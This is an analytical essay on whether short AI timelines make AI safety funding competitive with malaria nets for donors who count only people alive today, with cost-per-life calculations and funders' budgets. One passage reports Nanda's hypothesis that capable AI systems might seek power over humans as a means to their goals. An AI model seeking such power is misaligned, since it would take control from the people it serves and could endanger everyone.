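# Short AI timelines, people alive today, and the splitting of philanthropic budgets by cause

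## The question and the ideas it depends on

Donors who try to do the most good per dollar often choose between two causes. One is cheaply preventing deaths in poor countries, many of them deaths of small children. The other is preventing global catastrophes, particularly one that advanced artificial intelligence might cause. The best-known argument for preventing catastrophes depends on the huge number of people who may live in future centuries, and many donors reject that argument or aren't moved by it.

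Suppose a donor with a million dollars cares about people alive today and gives no weight to future generations. Someone she trusts tells her that AI may kill everyone within the next few decades, including her, her family and the children whom a bednet would have saved from malaria. Should she spend the money on bednets or on AI safety research?

At recent prices the nets would save about 180 lives. The effect of the research is less certain. It would most likely do nothing measurable, with some small chance of helping to prevent eight billion deaths. Half of the dispute is about how small that chance is and whether it is worth more than 180 lives. The other half is about Open Philanthropy, a large American funder that renamed itself Coefficient Giving in November 2025. For years it has paid for both malaria prevention and AI safety from separate budgets. If AI threatens people alive now,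 it is fair to ask why those budgets are separate.

### Transformative AI, timelines and existential risk

*Transformative AI* means AI that changes the world at least as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. The definition concerns only effects, so a system that could not drive a car would still qualify if it remade the economy by multiplying the pace of scientific research.

A person's *AI timelines* are the probabilities they assign to transformative AI, or some other stated level of AI, arriving by various dates. People often quote a single year, which leaves out most of this information. The blogger Scott Alexander (2022), in *“Long-Termism” vs. “Existential Risk”*, cites a fuller forecast from Ajeya Cotra, then an analyst at Open Philanthropy, who gave a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2031 and a 50% chance by 2052. Someone with that forecast thinks it as likely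 as not that transformative AI won't have arrived by 2052, but still has reason to plan for the early 2030s. Timelines are "short" when they put much of the probability within the next couple of decades, when most people alive today would still be living.

Cotra wrote her forecast with budgets in mind. In a 2021 interview with Robert Wiblin, *Ajeya Cotra on worldview diversification and how big the future could be*, she recalled that around 2018 and early 2019 Open Philanthropy was planning to expand its giving and had to decide which broad outlooks and focus areas would get most of the new money. AI timelines seemed to her about the most urgent of the factual questions that could affect that decision.

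An *existential risk* is a risk that humanity dies out or permanently loses most of its potential. For a donor who cares about present people, those two outcomes are far apart. Extinction kills everyone she cares about. A permanent loss of potential might kill nobody: the philosopher William MacAskill, in a comment under Alexander's post, worries about a future in which engineers do get AI to behave as intended and somebody then uses it to lock in bad values for good. People alive today could live out comfortable lives in such a world. The argument from present people is therefore mainly an argument about extinction, or about disasters that come close to it. (A catastrophe that killed 99% of humanity would be almost as bad, to this donor, as one that killed all of it. To someone who cares chiefly about the generations to come, the surviving 1% could make most of the difference.)

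### Whose lives count

*Longtermism*, as MacAskill defines it, is the view that protecting future generations should be a key moral priority for people today. *Strong longtermism* is the view that it should be the top priority. MacAskill argues publicly for the weaker view, partly because he is more confident of it and partly because he thinks both views currently lead to the same actions most of the time.

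Alexander gives an example in which longtermists disagree with everyone else. A funder can either lift a billion people out of poverty for certain, or buy a 1% chance of preventing a nuclear war that would kill all ten billion people then alive. If poverty is a tenth as bad as death, each option is worth 100 million deaths averted, so someone counting only the people alive at the time should be indifferent. A longtermist should strongly prefer to stop the war, because it would also prevent every later generation from existing. Alexander admits that he had to rig the numbers to get this disagreement, since no funder is ever offered a certain way to lift a billion people out of poverty. He thinks such cases rarely come up in practice.

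The disagreement stems from a question in population ethics, the branch of philosophy about choices that affect who will exist. On the *total view*, as Cotra explains it, creating an extra person with a life worth living is roughly as good as saving a life. On a *person-affecting view*, an outcome is better or worse only if it is better or worse for particular people, and adding happy people to the world does not count as a benefit.

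Person-affecting views differ over which people to include. The narrow version, sometimes called presentism, counts only people who already exist. A wider version, necessitarianism, also counts people who will exist whatever the donor decides. If AI killed everyone twenty years from now, the victims would include a girl born ten years from now. The wider view counts her, provided that the donor's choice doesn't affect whether she is born, but the narrow view does not. Neither view counts people who would have been born later if the catastrophe had not happened, and the longtermist's case rests mostly on them.

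At about 130 million births a year, a catastrophe twenty years from now would kill more than two billion people who do not exist today. By then, roughly a billion of the people alive now will have died of something else. So on the narrow view, a catastrophe matters less the later it comes, and one in 2150 would hardly matter, since almost nobody now living will see it. A longtermist would regard extinction in 2150 as about as terrible as extinction in 2040. Timelines therefore matter more to an argument about present people than to one about the far future.

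### Two meanings of "near-term"

*Near-termism* is the usual name for giving that a donor can justify by its benefits to humans or animals over a fairly short horizon, without relying on the value of a vast future. The name is unfortunate because "near-term" can mean either that the harm will come soon or that the donor has certain standards about whose interests count and what kind of evidence she wants before she gives.

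Alexander observes that the typical biosecurity project funded by the Long-Term Future Fund, a longtermist grantmaker, aims to stop pandemics in the next 10 to 30 years. That is near-term work, and most of the people such a pandemic would kill are already alive. The project still counts as longtermist because the fund's case for it includes the flourishing future that extinction would prevent. AI safety has been classed as longtermist for the same reason, whatever anyone believes about AI timelines.

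A near-termist does not necessarily hold a person-affecting view either. Cotra said that the near-termist side of Open Philanthropy does not set the value of the future at zero. Some of its adherents doubt the total view. Others doubt that anyone can do much about existential risk, or distrust work with poor feedback loops, where a funder may wait years to learn whether a grant did any good. Cotra also thought that the longtermist camp was "more into philosophy".

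These differences matter to the dispute because donors who support the same cause for different reasons may respond differently to the same news. One donor might give to malaria charities because she counts only present people, and another because he will not fund what he cannot check. News that AI could kill everyone by 2045 ought to make the first donor reconsider. It may not change the second donor's mind, since an earlier date does not by itself make the results of AI safety research easier to verify.

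### What a life costs, and who is paying

The malaria side of the comparison has a price largely because of GiveWell, an American organisation that researches charities and recommends where donors should send their money. GiveWell directed $427 million in 2025 and expects its total for 2026 to approach or pass $1 billion. Its best-known figure is the *cost per life saved*: money spent, divided by the expected number of deaths averted. GiveWell (2021), in the November 2025 update of its page on impact estimates, gives these averages for grants from 2022 to 2024:

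| Programme | Charity | Cost per life saved |
|---|---|---|
| Vitamin A supplements | Helen Keller Intl | $3,500 |
| Malaria medication | Malaria Consortium | $4,000 |
| Incentives for vaccination | New Incentives | $4,500 |
| Malaria nets | Against Malaria Foundation | $5,500 |

The round figure of $5,000 per life saved, common in arguments about AI and charity, is still about right. A net costs about $6 to deliver, and at these averages it takes about 900 nets to save one life. The cost per life also varies a good deal from place to place. In March 2024, GiveWell made two grants for the same malaria medication, which worked out to around $3,500 per life saved in the Nigerian state of Borno and $6,500 in Togo.

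A donor deciding what to do next needs the *marginal* cost-effectiveness, meaning the good that the next dollar does, and the average can mislead her about it. GiveWell illustrates this with a hypothetical distribution of malaria nets. The first $1 million goes to the districts with the most malaria and saves 200 lives, at $5,000 each. A further $2 million goes where there is less malaria and saves 250 lives, at $8,000 each. The average over the whole programme is about $6,700 per life, but no donor faces that price. The difference matters in 2026 because funding is growing rapidly. GiveWell's *Scaling Our Impact, With Support From a $1 Billion Commitment* (2026) reports that the organisation has lowered the bar that a programme must clear from 8 times its benchmark to 6 times. Most of what it funds is well above the bar, but a figure of $5,000 per life may somewhat overstate the good that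 the next dollar does.

Putting AI safety on the same scale requires an estimate of *absolute risk reduction*, the fall in the probability of catastrophe in percentage points. A programme that halves a 20% risk reduces it by ten points, while one that halves a 2% risk reduces it by one point and saves a tenth as many lives in expectation. Multiplying the absolute reduction by the number of people the catastrophe would kill gives the expected lives saved, and dividing the programme's cost by that number gives a cost per expected life saved that can be compared with GiveWell's. The hard part is estimating the risk reduction, which no trial can measure in the way that trials have tested vitamin A and nets.

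Open Philanthropy began as a partnership between GiveWell and Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, and became an independent organisation in June 2017 (GiveWell 2017). Moskovitz co-founded Facebook and Asana; Tuna, his wife, left a reporting job at the *Wall Street Journal* to run their giving. According to Stanford PACS's *Philanthropy at an Inflection Point*, Good Ventures has no staff of its own, and almost all of the couple's grants follow Open Philanthropy's recommendations. The couple plan to give away the vast majority of their wealth within their lifetimes. When Open Philanthropy renamed itself Coefficient Giving, it explained that it wanted to serve many donors and was turning its programme areas into funds that others could join (Coefficient Giving 2025). By September 2026 it had given away $7 billion, most of it from Tuna and Moskovitz, and was on course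 to give $2 billion that year (Smith 2026, *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*).

In 2021 Cotra described three budgets, or *cause buckets*: a longtermist one, a near-termist one for humans, and a near-termist one that also counts animals. The organisation calls this *worldview diversification*, which means splitting the money among several plausible sets of moral and factual beliefs instead of spending it all on the one that looks best. The practice continued after the organisation was renamed Coefficient Giving. Its chief executive, Alexander Berger, wrote in the *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) that it still faces some "zero-sum budget decisions across worldviews and funds".

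Global health has received the largest share of Tuna and Moskovitz's giving so far, according to a profile in Forbes India, and that funding is growing fast. In July, Coefficient Giving announced that it would allocate $1 billion to GiveWell's recommendations for 2026 (*Increasing Our 2026 Allocation to GiveWell’s Recommendations to $1 Billion*, 2026). At the end of November it committed another $3.5 billion, including $2 billion for malaria, which brings the total for 2026 through 2028 to $4.5 billion (Reid, *$3.5 Billion in Additional Commitments to GiveWell’s Recommendations for 2027–2028*, 2026). The July announcement also described AI as something that "may be transformative in the coming years". Spending on technical AI safety, one part of the funder's AI work, rose from $46 million in 2024 to $157 million in 2025. The same funder is therefore committing billions to saving lives from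 malaria and other diseases while holding that AI may soon transform the world.

### Two claims

The debate over all this mixes up two claims, which deserve separate names.

The *urgency claim* is that short timelines make AI risk a priority for the sake of people alive today. Besides short timelines, the claim requires that AI have a real chance of killing people, that money can lower that chance, and that the next dollar would lower it by enough to compete with malaria nets and vitamin A supplements. If transformative AI were certain to arrive in 2030 but no grant could change the outcome, a donor with a million dollars should buy nets.

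The *budget claim* is that if AI risk is a priority for present people, separate budgets for each cause are no longer justified. Someone can accept the urgency claim and reject this one. She might agree that AI safety saves more present lives per dollar on the best available estimate, but still reserve money for work whose results she can check, because she doesn't trust the estimate enough to base her whole budget on it. Conversely, a sceptic who thinks the danger from AI is tiny can accept that, if it were large, a protected global health budget would no longer be justified.

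An intermediate position is to keep the human near-termist bucket, with its own money and standard, but spend that money on AI safety whenever AI safety work saves present lives more cheaply than bed nets do. This would preserve the principle of worldview diversification but greatly change where the money goes.

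## The case that AI risk is a priority for people alive today

### A danger within one lifetime

In 2022, several writers in effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and then do it, complained that their colleagues were explaining AI risk in the wrong order. Their colleagues first told newcomers that people in the distant future matter as much as people today, and only then that AI might be dangerous. These writers thought the part about the distant future could wait if AI might kill the newcomers themselves.

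Alexander made this complaint in *"Long-Termism" vs. "Existential Risk"*. His deliberately blunt summary for readers under about 50, based on Cotra's forecast (many newer ones are earlier), was that "unaligned AI might kill you and everyone you know". *Unaligned* AI is AI that pursues goals its developers did not intend. The pitch he wanted to replace began by asking people whether their descendants in the year 30,000 deserve the same moral weight as they do. He thought it lost some listeners unnecessarily and led the rest to argue about whether anyone can foresee the effects of their actions that far ahead, when he wanted them to argue about whether they were likely to die soon.

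Alexander allowed some exceptions to his view that longtermists and other thoughtful donors rarely disagree in practice. A longtermist might fund work that raised economic growth by 0.01% a year, because the gain would compound over many centuries, or work that slowly improved a civilisation's values. But he rarely saw longtermists do either unless the work also had nearer effects. He thought most of them expected AI to end or transform civilisation within about a hundred years, so they concentrated on the years before that, as a donor who cares about present people would. MacAskill replied that any such agreement is fragile. Alexander suspected that longtermists who also gave to other causes were mostly dividing their budgets among several moral views, much as Open Philanthropy does with its worldviews.

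To support the claim, Alexander calculated that in a world of seven billion people, lowering the chance of extinction by one in a million saves 7,000 lives in expectation. Charities of the kind GiveWell recommends would have needed about $30 million to save that many. He doubted that longtermists ever ask for $30 million to achieve so little, partly because nobody can reliably calculate a probability that small, and partly because he thought the money could probably achieve much more. If he was right about what the money could achieve, AI safety saves present lives more cheaply than malaria nets do, even without counting future generations. However, he gave no evidence that $30 million could achieve that much, and the urgency claim depends on it.

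Neel Nanda (2022), in *Post 45*, similarly advised people who introduce others to effective altruism to simplify their pitches to "Holy Shit, X-Risk". Nanda worked on AI safety and had recently joined the AI company Anthropic. He was highly sceptical of the total view, had some sympathy for person-affecting views, and cared more about people alive now than about people in the distant future, but these views made little difference to what he did for a living. He thought two factual claims were enough to justify most of what the movement recommended: that AI has at least a 1% chance of causing human extinction within his lifetime, and that a pandemic, most plausibly an engineered one, has at least a 0.1% chance.

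Nanda's argument for the 1% threshold starts from the human brain. Evolution produced it under severe constraints, including the energy it uses and the width of the birth canal, so engineers may well produce something more intelligent. Gorillas survive today largely because humans want them to, and humans could end up in the same position. Nanda was most worried about systems that are better than people at important tasks, can make and carry out plans, and understand what they would gain from power over people. Such a system might seek power as a means to almost any goal. He did not think this argument was obviously right. He put the risk at 10–20%, with high uncertainty, but he wanted a threshold that fairly sceptical readers could accept.

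Nanda also tried to avoid relying on expected value, which multiplies the size of an outcome by its probability, because some people distrust it when the probability is small. People who have never heard of expected value still insist that bridges and planes have far less than a 0.1% chance of disaster. He also didn't limit his argument to literal extinction, which would require the deaths of even isolated people such as Australian farmers and the crews of nuclear submarines. He thought the collapse of civilisation was bad enough to justify spending a career trying to prevent it. He accepted that a reasonable person could agree with all of this and still think global poverty or factory farming is a bigger problem.

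A 1% chance of extinction is a serious danger, since it amounts to 82 million expected deaths in a world of 8.2 billion people. But Nanda's thresholds concern only the size of the danger, and a donor also has to know how much her money would reduce it.

### One man's chance of dying from AI

In July 2022, a pseudonymous AI safety researcher, AISafetyIsNotLongtermist (2022), estimated his own chance of dying from AI in *My Most Likely Reason to Die Young is AI X-Risk*. He was 23 and lived in the United Kingdom. For each year up to 2052, he multiplied Cotra's probability that the decisive kind of AI would arrive that year by 7.9%, the chance that its arrival would lead to an existential catastrophe. The 7.9% came from a report by the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith. Adding up the years gave a 3.7% chance that AI would kill him within three decades. British actuarial tables gave him a 5.3% chance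 of dying from anything else in the same period. If he died by 2052, the chance that AI would be the cause was therefore 3.7 out of 9.0, or 41%. No other single cause accounted for more than a quarter of the remaining deaths, so by his estimate AI was the most likely cause.

A commenter called nostalgebraist found that the spreadsheet mistakenly counted some futures in which the man died of something else before AI could kill him. Only 5.3% of such men die of other causes in that time, so correcting the mistake cannot lower the 3.7% figure below about 3.5%.

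Nostalgebraist's other objection was that the 41% should not motivate anyone. A man who dies before he is 53 is unusually likely to have been hit by a bus and unusually unlikely to have had Alzheimer's disease, but young men should not worry more about buses than about Alzheimer's for that reason. AISafetyIsNotLongtermist agreed that his figures did not give anyone a selfish reason to work on AI safety, because one person's effect on the risk is tiny. But he pointed out that someone who dies young loses more years of life. If he avoids the bus he may live another 60 years, whereas if he avoids Alzheimer's something else will probably kill him soon afterwards. This seems right, and it is a reason to count years of life as well as lives.

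The inputs are less certain than the arithmetic. The author warned that his numbers were probably too high, because almost everyone who had studied these questions seriously was already inclined to worry about them. Carlsmith's estimate also includes futures in which humanity permanently loses control but survives, so it overstates the chance of death. On the other hand, the author assumed the same 7.9% risk whenever AI arrived, although he expected the true risk to be substantially higher if it came early, because researchers would have less time to make it safe. His own guess was 25%, with even odds of arrival by 2040.

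He did not claim to have shown that AI safety is the best cause on a person-affecting view. His answer to that was "probably not", since a donor would also have to consider how tractable the problem is, what progress costs, and what fraction of today's people will still be alive at each date. (He expected the case to succeed if she valued the long-term future at even two to ten times as much as the present.)

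### From a risk to a cost per life

All of those considerations can go into one formula. It is the usual cost per expected life saved, with one adjustment for a donor who cares about people alive today. Some of them will die of other causes before the catastrophe would have happened, and preventing it does nothing for them, so the formula includes only the share who will still be alive:

**Cost per life saved = spending ÷ (people now alive × share still alive at the date of the catastrophe × absolute risk reduction)**

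Suppose that $1 billion of AI safety work lowers the chance of extinction by 0.01 percentage points, or one in 10,000, and that the catastrophe would come in ten years, when about 92% of people alive today will still be living. The work would save about 750,000 of their lives in expectation, at roughly $1,300 each, making it nearly four times as cost-effective as a charity that saves a life for $5,000. If the same money lowers the risk by only 0.001 points, a difference nobody can measure, each life costs about $13,000 and the charity is the better choice.

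A donor can also calculate how much AI safety work would have to reduce the risk of extinction to match the charity. At $5,000 a life, $1 billion saves 200,000 people, or one in every 41,000 people in the world. Leaving aside deaths before the catastrophe, AI safety work breaks even if $1 billion lowers the chance of extinction by one in 41,000, or about 0.0024 percentage points. Alexander's figures imply a slightly higher threshold of 0.0033 points, because he assumed a smaller world population and GiveWell's charities spent less to save a life at the time.

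The same calculation applies to real budgets. The $157 million that Coefficient Giving spent on technical AI safety in 2025 would have saved about 31,000 lives at $5,000 each. To save as many people alive today in expectation, that spending had to lower the chance of extinction by about one in 260,000.

How hard it is to break even depends on how large the risk is. If AI has a 10% chance of killing everyone, $1 billion breaks even by removing one part in 4,100 of that risk. At Nanda's threshold of 1%, it must remove one part in 410. For a sceptic who puts the risk at 0.01%, it must remove about a quarter, which would be hard to do with $1 billion. People who think the risk is high therefore tend to find the urgency claim almost obvious, even if they're pessimistic about most AI safety research.

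### Why the date matters

The share of people still alive is where timelines enter the formula. Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley, in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, use a simple method to estimate it for the United States. They compare the number of Americans in 2025 with the projected number aged ten or over in 2035, and find that the later group is 6.45% smaller. (This understates deaths somewhat, because immigrants who arrive in between count towards the later group.)

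The method works better for the world, which has no immigrants. On current projections the world will have about 8.9 billion people in 2035, of whom about 1.3 billion will be under ten. The other 7.6 billion are alive today, and they are about 92% of the present population. Similar but rougher sums for later dates give these figures:

| Years until the catastrophe | Share of today's people still alive | Risk reduction that $1 billion must buy, in percentage points |
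|---|---|---|
| 10 | 92% | 0.0027 |
| 20 | 84% | 0.0029 |
| 30 | 73% | 0.0033 |
| 50 | 50% | 0.0049 |
| 100 | under 1% | over 0.24 |

The donor needs to believe that the catastrophe would come within the lifetimes of most people now living, but not that it would come in the next few years. Whether it would come in ten years or thirty makes little difference to the case, and less than the uncertainty about what the money achieves, though a gap of a hundred years would make an enormous difference.

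Nobody knows the date, so she has to average over several possible dates. If half of the risk reduction concerns a catastrophe in ten years and half concerns one in fifty, the share to use is about 71%. If she holds the wider person-affecting view, the share does not shrink, because births over the coming decades will more than replace the people who die.

### Counting years instead of lives

The comparison so far has treated all deaths equally, regardless of age. But GiveWell's malaria programmes mostly save small children, who can expect to live about 60 more years, which is more than the average person has left. Shulman and Thornley calculate that a catastrophe that killed every American in 2033 would destroy about 14.6 billion years of life, or roughly 44 years per person. The world's population is younger than America's but doesn't live as long, so 44 is a reasonable guess for the world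 too.

If the malaria charity spends $5,000 to give someone 60 more years, each year of life costs about $83. To match that, $1 billion of AI safety work must lower the risk of an immediate catastrophe by about 0.0033 percentage points. If the donor counts lives saved instead of years of life, the required reduction is 0.0024 percentage points.

If the catastrophe is 20 years away, the gap widens. Today's 8.2 billion people have about 360 billion years of life left in total. They will live about 150 billion of those in the next 20 years whether or not the catastrophe happens. That leaves about 210 billion years for the catastrophe to destroy, or around 30 for each person still alive. The break-even reduction rises to nearly 0.006 percentage points, or about one in 17,000. So the date matters more to a donor who counts years, but the reduction she needs is still small.

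These figures assume ordinary lifespans. Vladimir Nesov, commenting on the post by AISafetyIsNotLongtermist, argued that anyone who is still alive a few years after advanced AI arrives may be able to live as long as they like. In that case, each person killed by AI would lose far more than 30 or 44 years of life.

### The argument from government cost-benefit analysis

Shulman made a related argument about what governments should spend in *Carl Shulman on the common-sense case for existential risk work* (2021), an interview with 80,000 Hours, which advises people on careers that do good. He was then a research associate at Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute. He said that American government agencies already spend up to $4 million to save one citizen's life. By that standard, the death of all Americans would be a loss of about $1,300 trillion. If the risk of extinction this century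 is one in six, as the philosopher Toby Ord has estimated, then removing a hundredth of that risk is worth $2.2 trillion to the United States. Shulman thought that intelligent spending could achieve this for far less, and that the benefits would likely be more than 1,000 times the cost.

This version also counts people not yet born, because it covers a century and many of the Americans a catastrophe would kill in that time are not alive today. Shulman's later paper with the philosopher Thornley avoids this by covering only the next ten years.

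Their argument covers nuclear war and pandemics as well as AI. They define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least five billion people. They take their probabilities mainly from Ord, who gives 10% for an existential catastrophe from AI in the next hundred years, 3% for one from engineered pandemics, and 5% for a full-scale nuclear war. Ord got the 10% by combining a 50% chance of human-level AI by 2120 with a 20% chance that it then leads to catastrophe. If the three risks are independent, the chance of at least one is about 17% per century, or 1.85% per decade if spread evenly. The world will have fewer than nine billion people until 2035, so such an event would kill at least five in every nine, which gives the average American about a 1% chance of dying in one within ten years. That is roughly ten times the chance of dying in a car accident.

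Shulman and Thornley acknowledge that spreading the risk evenly is questionable, because the most dangerous years for AI may be more than a decade away. They think this is at least partly offset by the likelihood that people will be better prepared later.

They then propose measures including vaccine prototypes, better laboratory safety, monitoring of wastewater for new pathogens, arms control, and research on AI safety and governance. They expect all the measures together to cost less than $400 billion over a decade and to lower the risk of a global catastrophe by at least 0.1 percentage points. To make that reduction plausible, they ask the reader to imagine a huge number of worlds that differ in every way people are uncertain about this one. They claim that the measures would prevent a catastrophe this decade in at least one in 1,000 of those worlds. This is a judgement, and they say they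 don't have room to defend it in full.

To price the benefit, they use the *value of a statistical life*, the standard figure in American cost-benefit analysis. It is based on what people will pay to reduce small risks of death. If 10,000 people would each pay $700 to avoid a one-in-10,000 chance of dying this year, together they would pay $7 million to prevent one expected death. American agencies estimate these amounts mainly from the extra wages people demand for dangerous jobs. The Department of Transportation's main figure for 2021 was $11.8 million, with a range from about $7 million to $16.5 million.

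Shulman and Thornley take the bottom of that range, which is still more than a thousand times what GiveWell's charities pay to save a life. A cut of 0.1 points in the risk saves at least 181,500 of 330 million Americans in expectation, and at $7 million each those lives are worth $1.27 trillion. The authors then assume that the government pays all the costs at once and gets the benefit only after ten years, and they discount the benefit by 7% a year. It comes to $646 billion. They also give a version with assumptions that they consider more reasonable:

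| | Cautious assumptions | Assumptions the authors prefer |
|---|---|---|
| Risk reduction over the decade | 0.1 points | 0.5 points |
| Value of a statistical life | $7 million | $11.8 million |
| Annual discount rate | 7% | 3% |
| Benefit to Americans | $646 billion | $8.05 trillion |
| Benefit for each dollar of cost | $1.60 | $20 |

About 80% of the years of life that Americans would lose in a 2035 catastrophe belong to people who were already alive in 2025. Their share of the cautious benefit is worth about $517 billion, which is still more than the $400 billion cost. The margin is thinner if the government prices years of healthy life instead of lives. At $100,000 a year, the cautious benefit is about $412 billion for all Americans, including those born after 2025.

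The items in Shulman and Thornley's proposal add up to about $320 billion, of which AI safety and governance might take up to $10 billion and pandemic defences take most of the rest. A favourable result for the whole list therefore does not show that the AI part is worth its cost. A government can justify much of the pandemic spending without any estimate of unprecedented disasters, because COVID-19 cost the United States an estimated $16 trillion and history suggests that a pandemic about that bad happens roughly once a century. AI has no such record, and Shulman and Thornley call their AI estimates the most speculative of the three.

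Still, the AI part only has to reduce risk slightly to pass the government's test. On the cautious assumptions, and counting only Americans alive in 2025, $10 billion is worth spending if it lowers the risk of a global catastrophe by about 0.002 percentage points, or one in 52,000. That is roughly 1/540 of the risk from AI over the decade, if Ord's 10% is right and the risk is spread evenly over time.

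The authors leave longtermism out partly because many people reject its central premise, that it would be an overwhelming loss if future generations never existed. They also think the premise justifies too much. A government that accepted it would have reason to demand extreme sacrifices from living citizens for tiny reductions in risk. It might cut pensions and medical care to pay for underground colonies whose residents train to rebuild civilisation and never meet anyone from outside. Voters would not put up with this for long. The authors argue that a government that applied its usual cost-benefit test to catastrophes would reduce existential risk by almost as much, with a policy that voters could accept. They leave longtermists the smaller job of persuading the public to pay for things such as refuges that do little for people alive today but would help civilisation recover.

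If the case is this strong on ordinary grounds, governments might be expected to have acted on it already. In the interview with 80,000 Hours, Shulman explained their inaction by saying that rare disasters seldom matter much in politics. Governments spend more on flood defences after a great flood, then lose interest as memories fade, although the chance of another flood in any given year has not changed. He expected them to do worse with dangers nobody has yet experienced, including advanced AI.

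## The case that concern for present people is not enough

Even if AI were the most likely cause of a donor's early death, AI safety might not be the best use of her money. Several writers who take AI risk seriously have compared what the next dollar would achieve if spent on AI safety or on malaria nets, and some doubt that AI safety would do more good unless one gives some weight to future generations.

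### A table of rough prices

In August 2022 a contributor to the Effective Altruism Forum, an online discussion site, set out to test the arguments that Alexander, Nanda and others had made there that year. The contributor found it suspicious that people who care about future generations and people who don't should both end up working on AI risk. The test therefore gave future people no weight at all, and priced each cause by the present lives it might save:

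| Cause | Rough cost per life saved, or the equivalent |
|---|---|
| Existential risk in general | $125 to $1,250 |
| AI risk | $375 |
| Animal welfare | $450 |
| Engineered pandemics | $1,000 |
| Nuclear war | $1,250 |
| GiveWell's charities | $4,500 |

The AI figure starts from an estimate by 80,000 Hours, then several years old, that another $100 million a year would reduce AI risk by 1%. The contributor did not know how many years of spending this meant and supposed 30, for a total of $3 billion. Nor was it clear whether 1% meant a whole percentage point or a hundredth of the existing risk, and the contributor chose the hundredth. With Ord's 10% as the total risk, the spending lowers the chance of catastrophe by 0.1 percentage points and saves 8 million people in expectation:

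**$100 million × 30 ÷ (8 billion × 0.01 × 0.1) = $375 per life**

On the other reading of 1%, the price would have been $37.50.

Some of the other rows have weaker support. A published paper estimated that $250 billion would remove 1% of the risk from pandemics, or about $104,000 per life if the total risk is Ord's 3%. Because the paper described its estimate as conservative, the contributor cut the price a hundredfold. For nuclear war, the contributor assumed a 40% chance of a war that kills five billion people. The contributor meant to use the same tractability as for pandemics but cut the paper's figure only tenfold. A hundredfold cut would have given $125 per life. The top row comes from a proposed fund that would spend between $100 million and $1 billion for each 0.01 percentage points of existential risk it removed. As a commenter objected, this is what someone would be willing to pay,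 and nobody had shown that projects were available at that price.

Taken at face value, the table favours AI safety over GiveWell's charities by a factor of 12. The contributor still called the causes approximately equal, because numbers this rough could easily be wrong by a factor of 10 or 100. An error that large could go in either direction, but there are two reasons to expect the true cost of AI safety to be higher than the table shows. The people who estimate how much AI safety work achieves often do that work themselves, and the contributor suspected that high estimates help them stay motivated. Anyone who picks the cheapest row from a table of guesses will also tend to pick one where the guess was too low.

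Moskovitz, who funds much of the work on both causes, found these doubts less convincing. He wrote on Twitter that if work on existential risk is "merely 4-20X better" without counting future people, that is hardly a decisive reason to count them. Luke Muehlhauser, who worked on AI grants at Open Philanthropy, agreed that this followed from the estimates. But he thought AI risk was much harder to reduce than 80,000 Hours had assumed, given the grants a funder could actually make. Berger was sceptical for similar reasons.

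Another commenter pointed out that the table counts people who would die of something else first. Ord's 10% estimate covers a hundred years. If the risk is spread evenly over that period, on average only about half of the people alive today would still be alive when the catastrophe happened, so the cost per life saved through AI work roughly doubles, to about $750. If the catastrophe would come in ten years, the cost rises only to about $410. Short timelines therefore remove most of this objection, but they don't resolve the more important doubt about whether $3 billion would remove a hundredth of the risk.

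### Animals and other rivals

Someone who sets future people aside could fund animal welfare rather than malaria nets. The $450 figure for animal welfare came from another forum post, which estimated that campaigns for farm animals do about ten times as much good as GiveWell's charities. That estimate depends heavily on how much a chicken's suffering matters compared with a human's. One commenter thought that a more plausible weight would make work on factory farming 10 to 1,000 times as cost-effective as work on existential risk. Another estimated that campaigns for chickens do 10,000 times as much good as GiveWell's fund, but he assumed that a chicken matters twice as much as a person, which he admitted most people would reject.

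A more recent figure makes the trade easier to picture. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel told his listeners that $1 could get ten hens out of cages, according to Forbes' *AI boom je stvorio novu generaciju mladih filantropa*, an article in its Croatian edition. At that price, the $375 that might save one person from AI could instead spare 3,750 hens a life in a cage. A donor who thinks the hens matter more than the person has a better buy than AI safety, and she need not care about the far future to reach that conclusion. (Patel's appeal raised almost $2.5 million, mostly from people who worked at AI companies.)

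However, a strict presentist can't easily use this argument. Farmed chickens live between 40 days and two years, and reforms usually benefit the next flock, so hardly any of the birds her donation helps are alive when she makes it. If she gives no weight to people who don't exist yet, it seems inconsistent to give weight to chickens that don't exist yet. Animal welfare is a strong rival cause for near-termists who count future animals and doubt only their own ability to influence the far future.

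The contributor also answered Alexander's example of spending $30 million to reduce risk by one in a million. That equals $3 billion per 0.01 percentage points, which is only three times the upper end of the proposed fund's range, a difference well within the error of such estimates.

Alexander replied that he couldn't see which real decision depended on such figures. He said the effective altruism movement was spending more on global health than on animals and AI together, so it wasn't fully following near-termist calculations anyway. His own view rested on an intuition that human extinction would be "extra bad, even compared to many billions of deaths". The contributor pointed out that Alexander's original post hadn't mentioned this intuition, and thought that leaving it out of a pitch was somewhat dishonest if it was a large part of the reason for the conclusion. This seems right, especially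 when the listener is about to choose a career because of the pitch.

### A much less favourable estimate

A calculation posted on the forum four years before this exchange was far less favourable to existential risk reduction. In *The person-affecting value of existential risk reduction*, Lewis (2018) estimated the cost of each extra year of life if only people already alive counted. The world then had 7.6 billion people, with an average age of 38 and a life expectancy of 70.5 years. He therefore estimated, very roughly, that if everyone died tomorrow they would lose 32.5 years each, or 247 billion years in total. He assumed a 1% risk of extinction over the century, spread evenly, which is one in 10,000 each year. Following a paper on biological risks, he also assumed that spending $1 billion in a year would remove a hundredth of that year's risk.

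With these single numbers, $1 billion saves 247,000 years of life, at about $4,000 each. Lewis used ranges, and his model gave 330,000 expected years saved and a cost of $1,500 to $26,000 per year of life, with a mean of $9,200. That mean is too pessimistic for a donor who wants to maximize the expected years saved, because it gives the most weight to cases where the money achieves almost nothing. The relevant cost for her is $1 billion divided by 330,000 years, or about $3,000 per year. That is still about 36 times the $83 that a malaria charity spends per year of life saved.

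Lewis concluded that reducing existential risk was a good buy for someone with a person-affecting view, but probably not the best one. It compared well with the additional health care that rich countries pay for. He said people should be suspicious if it had ranked first, since it would be a coincidence if a cause that donors chose for the sake of the far future were also the best way to help people alive today. He also thought the result mattered to people unsure about population ethics. If they give some weight to the person-affecting view, reducing existential risk looks better overall if it is good on that view than if it is worthless.

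Lewis's cost per life is about $130,000 on the single-number assumptions, about 350 times the 2022 figure of $375. Almost all of the difference comes from two guesses. The 2022 calculation used a risk ten times as high, and assumed that removing a hundredth of that risk would cost $3 billion in total, while Lewis assumed $1 billion a year for a century.

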